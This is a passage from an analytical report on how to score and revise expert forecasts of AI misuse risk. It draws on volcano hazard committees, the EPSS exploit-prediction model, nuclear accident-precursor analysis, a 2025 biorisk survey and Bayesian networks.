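By 2031 the simple trend is above the experts' median forecast, even for rapid progress. The experts may be right to expect slower growth, since few things keep growing by 27% a year. If losses reach $80 billion, they will still be slightly below the trend from before the forecast, though people will be tempted to say that AI made cybercrime worse than the experts feared.

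The forecasts are also conditional on two scenarios for AI progress by 2030, so when the FBI publishes its total for 2026, nobody will know which forecast to score. The organisers could get an earlier score by also asking each expert how likely the two scenarios are and what total they expect if progress falls between them. Weighting these forecasts by probability would give an unconditional forecast for 2026, which the organisers could score as soon as the total appears.

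After readers pointed out an error in how the institute had framed one of the panel's early survey questions, the institute revised its report. An archived copy of the original wording and answers lets others check whether a correction like this changed only the description of the question.

### What the RAND archive can and can't settle

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which ran the question about attacks on infrastructure, left a much larger archive of 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people over seven seasons. Of its 409 published questions, 298 have scores. The archive includes each scored question's outcome and the history of the crowd's forecast, so anyone can check the crowd's early forecasts, not only its last one.

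The RAND Forecasting Initiative's rankings are less useful for validating risk estimates. They use a relative Brier score, which compares forecasters with others on the same questions, so someone can rank first even if everyone was badly wrong. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reports that the initiative's professional forecasters beat the crowd that year. This is good evidence that they were better than the crowd, but it doesn't show that either group was well calibrated about AI.

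The AI rankings also show the problem of small samples. In a 2024 copy of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* page, seven of the top ten forecasters had answered only one question. The leader had answered 21, which is a far more convincing record. Requiring a minimum number of questions would have removed most of the others, and a risk modeller looking for experts should set that minimum before reading the names.

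### Eruptions on Montserrat

Volcanologists have scored experts' probabilities of dangerous events for much longer. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 and killed 19 people in June 1997. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how a scientific committee then assessed the danger consistently for more than 17 years, usually meeting every six months. Its experts typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios, such as an explosion or a large collapse of the lava dome, and estimated the probability of each happening in the next 12 months. The committee used Cooke's classical model to combine their estimates.

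*Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives a typical question put to a volcanic advisory committee: given current conditions, how likely is it that the next significant development will be fresh lava within a year? The committee's combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Many estimates of AI misuse are about as vague. One outcome would provide almost no evidence of whether such an estimate was accurate, but the committee could test 110 forecasts.

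Of those, 84 had positive skill and 26 had zero or negative skill. Among the 75 forecasts of life-threatening events, 61 had positive skill (81%, although both sources print 83%). Aspinall and Wadge conclude that the experts beat an uninformed baseline in the overwhelming majority of cases.

The result is encouraging, but counting positive scores is a lenient test. If an event happens in 20% of years and a forecaster says 10% every year, the forecaster gets a positive score in the 80% of years without the event, despite underestimating the risk by half. The count also gives every miss equal weight, although Aspinall notes that some were important life-threatening scenarios. An average skill score over all 110 forecasts would be more informative, ideally with a separate one for the deadliest events.

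The committee also had to handle forecasts that became invalid before their period ended. A probability for the coming year assumes the volcano's present state, which a major collapse in March would change. Aspinall and Wadge treat an assessment as valid only until the next significant event. Estimates for "current" AI models become invalid in much the same way. The record can still include the original forecast, but it should note when the forecast's assumptions stopped holding, according to a rule the organisers set beforehand.

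### Exploited software flaws

The closest parallel in cybersecurity is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use each publicly known software flaw. Because it is a statistical model, it can make far more forecasts than any panel of experts. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that covered the first twelve months after a flaw became public. The second version shortened this to the next 30 days to suit the monthly cycle in which companies install fixes, so the outcome of every forecast is known within a month.

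In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) trained the third version of the model on data up to the end of October 2022. They used it to score flaws as they stood on 1 December, then checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. The Brier score was 0.0162, which they call "objectively very low". A low score is easy to get when the event is rare, so the result needs to be compared with a reference. Almost 8,000 of roughly 192,000 known flaws had recorded exploitation that December, about 4.2%. Someone who gave every flaw a 4.2% chance would have scored about 0.040. The model's skill against that reference is 1 − 0.0162 / 0.040, or roughly 0.6. This is a strong result, especially since the reference used the actual December rate, which was known only afterwards.

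On a calibration plot, forecasts from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) closely matched the observed frequency of exploitation attempts. A common rule of thumb is to fix every flaw that the industry's standard severity scale rates as high or critical. Following it would have covered 82% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit, but a company would have had to fix 58% of all known flaws. With EPSS, it could have covered the same share by fixing 7.3%.

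Two features of the record are worth copying. The association of security teams that runs EPSS, FIRST, has published daily scores since January 2021, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*. Anyone can download the scores for a past day, so each one is a forecast that can't be changed after the outcome is known. Jacobs and colleagues also ran the two older versions on the same month of data as the new one, so readers can see that the new model improved and that its better results weren't just due to an easier month.

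However, outsiders can't repeat the whole exercise. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its code.

The outcome data are incomplete. They come from networks of sensors that recognise known attack patterns, so an attack without a known pattern leaves no record. The sensors also detect attacks over the internet better than attacks on cars or medical devices. The model learns from the same kind of data used to score it, so if the sensors missed half of the flaws that attackers used, the model could be perfectly calibrated to the sensor data and still give half the true probability.

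EPSS also leaves out undisclosed flaws. An AI system that finds new flaws, such as the one targeted by the exploit Google intercepted, could therefore make attackers more dangerous without affecting the scores until those flaws become public.

### What made scoring possible

One missed attack doesn't prove that EPSS failed. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* points out that the current version scores more than 250,000 flaws and that analysts can test all of those forecasts together. The company's *Introducing EPSS Version 4* reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 flaws a month. Montserrat had only 110 scored forecasts, collected over years of meetings. Both projects asked the same question repeatedly, with a short deadline each time, and instruments were already in place to record the outcomes.

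Both projects scored events that can lead to harm, rather than the harm itself. The Montserrat committee tested forecasts of what the volcano would do and calculated the danger to people separately. EPSS counts any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Counting failed attempts the same as successful ones avoids much of the trouble with missing failures. Scoring the earlier event also keeps the record useful when warnings work. If the authorities on Montserrat evacuate a valley and an eruption then buries it, the forecast of the eruption is still correct even though nobody dies.

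Forecasters could take the same approach to AI misuse by predicting attempts, such as how many of a fixed set of decoy systems AI agents will attack next month. The organisers would still need a way to recognise AI agents, and their record would cover only attacks that reach the decoys. Attackers might also change their behaviour in response to the forecasts. Jacobs and colleagues note that criminals could react to EPSS scores by switching to low-scoring flaws once defenders stop fixing them, but the researchers knew of no evidence that any had.

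## Revising an estimate after a match, a miss or no event

When an outcome contradicts an estimate, researchers need to work out what went wrong before changing the number. Suppose they ran the malware trial proposed earlier, and only 12 of 100 teams with OpenAI's o1 succeeded. Experts had predicted 32, compared with 25 of 100 teams without AI. If the true success rate were 32%, a result this low would almost never happen by chance, so the prediction was wrong. But if only nine of the teams without AI succeeded, the test network was probably harder to attack than the experts had assumed. AI would then have multiplied the success rate by 1.33, close to the predicted 1.28, although a ratio based on so few successes is very uncertain. The researchers would need to revise the baseline more urgently than the uplift.

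### Six causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Sign | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Bad estimate | The miss survives the other checks, and the same experts miss in the same direction on similar questions | The estimate |
| Unmet condition | The AI system couldn't do what the estimate assumed, or attackers had no access to it | Nothing, since the estimate remains untested |
| Poor outcome measure | A second source gives a very different count, or the count jumps when the method changes | The measure |
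| Newer AI system | The version differs from the one in the estimate, and a rerun with the original version gives the predicted result | Nothing, but the new system needs its own estimate |
| Safeguards | Logs show refusals or bans at the step where people failed, and the same model does better without safeguards | The estimate of access to the model |
| Defenders' response to the forecast | Attempts continue after a dated change in defences, but they succeed less often where defenders made the change | The estimate for protected targets |

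A miss can have several causes at once, and an expert can use any of them except a bad estimate as an excuse. An expert who does so should have to show evidence that the cause applied. For example, agents solved RAND's challenges months after its trial, but that isn't evidence against an estimate about the older models in the trial. An expert whose estimate also covered the later agents couldn't use that excuse.

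The defenders' response is probably the easiest excuse to abuse, because defenders are always changing something. Suppose forecasters warn that a newly disclosed flaw will let criminals into 30 of 100 companies. Sixty companies fix it, and criminals break into three of those and 12 of the other 40. The total of 15 is half the forecast, but the rate among companies that did nothing is 30%, as predicted. If criminals had broken into only four of the 40, the fixes would be a poor explanation for the miss. (The comparison isn't perfect, because companies that fix flaws quickly may have better security in general.)

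### Matches that come from cancelling errors

These checks are also useful after a match, because a match can be misleading. An expert who predicts 50 attacks when 100 occur will look accurate if investigators find only 50 of them.

Errors can also cancel inside a risk model. The invented example at the start of this report had three steps with success probabilities of 20%, 25% and 40%, which multiply to 2%. If the true probabilities were 10%, 50% and 40%, they would also multiply to 2%. A record of 20 successes in 1,000 attempts would match the model's estimate exactly, even though two of its three probabilities were wrong by a factor of two.

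Errors in the step estimates that cancel out in the total would matter once one of the steps changed. If a new AI system made the middle step certain to succeed, the model would predict a success rate of 8%, while the true rate would be 4%. A match on the total therefore gives little reason to trust a model's predictions about better AI, unless someone has also checked the steps.

### Updating by likelihood ratio

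Once the checks are done, the result still has to count for the right amount. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the result is under one estimate than under another. It changes the odds between the two estimates as follows:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In the malware pilot, Group A's answers for the hardest exercise averaged 72% and Group B's averaged 38%. If 14 of 20 teams succeeded in a trial, that result would be about 65 times as probable under Group A's figure as under Group B's. It would raise confidence in Group A's figure to about 98% for someone who had thought the two equally likely, and to about 87% for someone who had thought Group B's ten times as likely.

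Eleven successes out of 20 would be almost equally probable under both figures, so the odds would hardly change. But the result is more than three times as probable at a true rate of 55%, the observed rate, as at either group's figure. A likelihood ratio compares only the estimates it is given, so it makes sense to include a few that nobody on the panel proposed.

### The 2025 survey of epidemic risk

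Trials can produce large likelihood ratios because they produce many outcomes, but the best-known estimates of AI misuse risk concern a catastrophe, which is too rare to produce many. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Respondents then reconsidered that probability under 13 scenarios in which LLMs reached certain capabilities.

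About three quarters of the experts on the panel had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% without any conditions. This estimate, called the baseline in the survey, accounts for whatever AI the experts expected by 2028. The median rose to 1.5% if an LLM could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Estimates rose by similar amounts for several other capabilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

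Most respondents thought that no LLM would match the top team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found in tests that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. According to the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, o3 answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly, but it beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The institute thinks that LLMs have probably reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

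The forecast of when LLMs would reach the capability was therefore a clear miss, and the condition for the 1.5% estimate has been met. Taken literally, the median expert's answers imply that the risk is now 1.5%. But the respondents may have treated the test as a marker of rapid general AI progress. If so, they were describing a world in which LLMs could also do many other things that the test doesn't measure.

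The laboratory trial's forecasters give some reason for doubt, because when Parry and colleagues surveyed them after the o3 result, the forecasters' median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Some of them may not have known about o3's score, and the question wasn't exactly the same. Still, a panel that knew the score and believed that it raised the risk to 1.5% should have given a much higher estimate.

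The median expert in the 2025 survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the increase over 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that respondents also considered a rule requiring the leading models to be proprietary. Without such a rule, a safeguard on one company's model doesn't restrict a comparable model that anyone can download and modify.

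### What quiet years can show

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the true annual risk, and a year passes without an epidemic. The probability of no epidemic that year is 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one. The likelihood ratio is 0.997 / 0.985, or about 1.012 in favour of the lower estimate.

If the years are independent, their ratios multiply, so n years without an event favour the lower estimate by a factor of 1.012ⁿ. The table applies when the analyst starts with even odds and the risk stays constant.

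| What happens | Estimate it favours | Likelihood ratio | Probability that 1.5% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 0.3% | 1.012 | 49.7% |
| Ten quiet years | 0.3% | 1.13 | 47% |
| 50 quiet years | 0.3% | 1.8 | 35% |
| 190 quiet years | 0.3% | 10 | 9% |
| An epidemic in the first year | 1.5% | 5 | 83% |

Ten years without an epidemic should hardly change the odds between the two estimates, because such a period has a 97% chance of occurring at the lower estimate and an 86% chance at the higher one. It is therefore far from proof that the warnings were exaggerated. Nor would a first epidemic prove the higher estimate. It would multiply the odds in favour of 1.5% by five, and it would take about 133 years without another to bring them back to where they started.

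Investigators would also have to establish that people had caused the epidemic. If they could do so for only half of human-caused epidemics, it would take about 380 years without a confirmed case to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten. Both calculations assume constant risk, which is unrealistic because AI will change greatly long before then.

The fivefold likelihood ratio applies only when the cause of the epidemic is unknown. Suppose the extra 1.2 percentage points consist entirely of epidemics that could not happen without AI. If investigators found that an epidemic began with a laboratory accident in which AI played no part, that finding would be equally probable under both estimates. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the epidemic would not favor either estimate.

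Waiting can't show whether the safeguards work either. Distinguishing an annual risk of 1.25% from one of 0.4% would take almost 270 years without an event at the same tenfold standard. It would be much faster to place test orders with DNA companies, with the authorities' consent, and count how many of the suspicious ones get through.

### Testing parts and near-accidents

Testing part of the scenario this way gives a result within months, which can change the estimate for the whole, particularly if the experts have said in advance how they would respond to each possible result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this. The median forecaster put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that only 5% of beginners succeeded at the core tasks, and at 1.3% if it found that 50% did. Anyone who accepts those forecasts knows how far to revise their estimate after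 the next trial. After the first trial, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Nuclear safety has the longest experience with a related approach, studying accidents that nearly happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which calculated accident risk from the failure probabilities of individual parts. A review committee recommended checking such calculations against more operating data. The resulting programme began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

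Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, describe the first results. They screened about 19,400 reports of events at American reactors from 1969 to 1979, read 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. An event counted as a precursor if, for example, a safety function failed completely or the plant lost all outside power.

For each precursor, the researchers diagrammed the further failures that would have led to severe damage to the reactor core. If a safety system had been out of order, they estimated how many emergencies would normally occur during that time and how likely the backups were to fail. If an emergency had actually occurred, they estimated the probability that the remaining safety systems would fail. In both cases, they calculated the probability of severe core damage given what had already happened.

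Adding up those chances gives an expected number of accidents, even for a period in which none occurred. In an invented example, 40 precursors with a 1% chance each and ten with a 10% chance each add up to 1.4 expected accidents. Over 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), that is 2.8 per 1,000 reactor-years. The study's estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, according to an NRC summary.

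Many of Minarick and Kukielka's failure rates were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's median values, which they describe as reasonable agreement. But their estimate of the total was controversial because it was comparatively high, as the NRC later recalled. In an AI risk model, too, errors of that size in individual factors can produce a much larger error in the total. If three factors in a chain were each too low by a factor of ten, their product would be too low by a factor of 1,000.

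The total drew on 169 precursors, but Three Mile Island accounted for about half of it, so the estimate still depended on one accident. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, asked in his preface whether anyone could say if such an accident had been due once every four years or once every 100 years under the conditions of early 1979. On a simplified view, he wrote, the estimate might be two or three times too low, or ten to 100 times too high.

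The programme also had to account for changes that plants made to their equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* found signs of a lower risk in 1980 and 1981, although not every decrease was statistically significant. Those results didn't refute the estimate for 1969 to 1979, because they described plants that had changed. Analysts could see where failure rates had fallen by comparing reports on the same type of event from both periods.

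The programme still runs, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how it ranks events by the same kind of conditional probability. When an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, analysts calculated that the failure had raised the probability of core damage by one in 100,000 at one reactor and one in 200,000 at the other. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk, but a simple count would have given them the same weight as each of the others.

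### What it would take for AI misuse

An equivalent dataset for AI-assisted attacks would consist of intrusions that defenders stopped partway. If investigators recorded 50 intrusions that each had a 10% chance of ending in major damage, the expected number of attacks causing major damage would be five, whether or not any succeeded.

The nuclear version depended on two kinds of data that are mostly missing for AI misuse. American nuclear plants have had to file standard event reports since 1975, and comparable reports existed before that, but reports of AI misuse depend largely on what companies choose to publish. Engineers also had records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the chance that an interrupted attacker would have completed the remaining steps is usually another expert judgement. Unlike equipment, an attacker can also look for a way around an obstacle.

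### How little one tested step can settle

A successful test of one step may still leave the total risk very uncertain. In the malware pilot, a trial that settled whether the criminals' chance of success was 25% or 35% would reduce the uncertainty in the total risk by a factor of 1.4. The damage is often far more uncertain. GovAI's range for global cybercrime damage, for example, runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, a factor of ten.

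If the two uncertainties are independent and combine in the usual way for quantities that multiply, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 10.2 before the trial and 10 afterwards. The trial would have been expensive and would barely have narrowed the range for the total.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how uncertainty grows along a chain of estimates. His model for GovAI estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, using six quantities: the number of people with relevant backgrounds, the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try, the chance that the virus spreads widely, and the number of deaths. Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates. Their ranges spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the annual risk of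 an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

A laboratory trial could directly test one of these quantities, the share of people able to make a virus, but it cannot measure how many people would try to carry out an attack. Righetti defines one of his AI scenarios partly by a trial in which the share of science and engineering graduates able to make an influenza virus rises by ten percentage points. In his model, raising that share to 10% and changing nothing else leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one in a million of those graduates also tried to carry out an attack each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

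Testing the 25% or the 35% can still be worthwhile, because the result also shows whether the experts understand how AI helps attackers. But if the aim is to reduce uncertainty in the total, it makes more sense to start with the most uncertain quantity that can be measured.

### Estimating the parts or asking about the total

People disagree about whether to ask experts directly how much damage an AI system will cause or to break the estimate into parts. One possible reason to ask directly is that so much uncertainty remains after testing a part.

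The argument for splitting an estimate into parts is that narrow questions are easier to answer and test. Two experts who give different figures for total damage may be imagining different attackers, which is less likely when they are asked about a single step. The parts also show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know before deciding which safeguard to strengthen.

The opposing argument is that a model built from parts can leave out the factors that matter most. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, large losses lead companies to spend more on defence, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these effects, at least roughly, but a model that multiplies fixed numbers can't. If experts agree on every part but still disagree about the total, they presumably disagree with the model, and publishing only its output would hide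 that.

In Righetti's survey, reviewers estimated each part, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it. Several changed the result somewhat, but overall the model was a good approximation of their final estimates. In the AI scenario, the annual risk rose from 0.15% to 1.0% in Righetti's own calculation and from 0.1% to 0.6% in the reviewers' median estimates.

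This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and gave their totals right after seeing the model's answer, so their totals are not independent of it. He acknowledges the tradeoff between giving people fuller information and the risk of anchoring them to it. The respondents to the 2025 epidemic survey had not seen his figures, but their estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% cover all human-caused epidemics, so they can't confirm a figure for lone attackers.

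The experts among the reviewers gave estimates that are hard to reconcile. Their median risk of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, a factor of 1.4. The scenario didn't assume milder epidemics, so deaths should have roughly tripled too. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have thought that less skilled attackers would start smaller outbreaks. They would have had to state that assumption if they had used a model that multiplies the probability of an epidemic by the expected deaths per epidemic.

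A fair comparison would randomly assign experts to estimate either the parts or the total of a quantity that will soon be known, such as next year's reported losses from one type of fraud, and then score both sets of estimates against the outcome. Until someone has done this for AI misuse, it seems best to ask experts for both and investigate any large gap. If the parts imply $100 million in damage and the direct answers centre on $400 million, the experts can explain what they think the model has left out.

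### Carrying new evidence through a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. Each node has probabilities for its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. When an analyst enters an observation at one node, they can use the rules of probability to update the rest of the model.

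In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes unacceptable, with phishing as their case study. They value the networks for their ability to combine different kinds of evidence, show uncertainty openly and take in new information, but acknowledge that the method has important limitations.

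To see what a network adds, suppose an analyst thinks Group A's 72% and Group B's 38% are equally likely to be right for the malware step. As in the invented risk model, the other two steps succeed 20% and 40% of the time, and there are 1,000 attempts a year, with $5 million in damage per success. Expected annual damage is then $288 million if Group A is right and $152 million if Group B is, or $220 million on average.

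In a trial, 14 of 20 teams succeed. The simple update makes the analyst about 98% confident in Group A. But Group B argued that real companies are harder to attack than exercises, so the analyst adds a node for whether the test network was realistic and assigns a 50% chance that it was. The analyst also assumes that if the network was too easy, 72% of teams would succeed whichever group is right about real companies.

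| | Chance that Group A is right | Chance that the network was realistic | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial, with the extra node | 50% | 50% | $220 million |
| After it, if the network was certainly realistic | 98% | 100% | $286 million |
| After it, with the extra node | 66% | 34% | $242 million |

Adding the extra node lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of Group A from about 65 to 2, because an easy network would explain the result just as well. The trial also makes the analyst more likely to suspect that the network was easy. If a later check showed that the network closely resembled a real company's, entering that fact would raise the expected damage to $286 million without another trial.

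The network's conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers and arrows people put into it. The 50% chance of a realistic network is also an elicited estimate, and it affected the conclusion more than the difference between 14 successes and the eight or so that Group B's figure implies. A missing arrow can distort the conclusion as much as a bad number. If two security companies describe the same campaign and the analyst enters their reports as independent evidence, a likelihood ratio of 3 would be counted twice, as 9.
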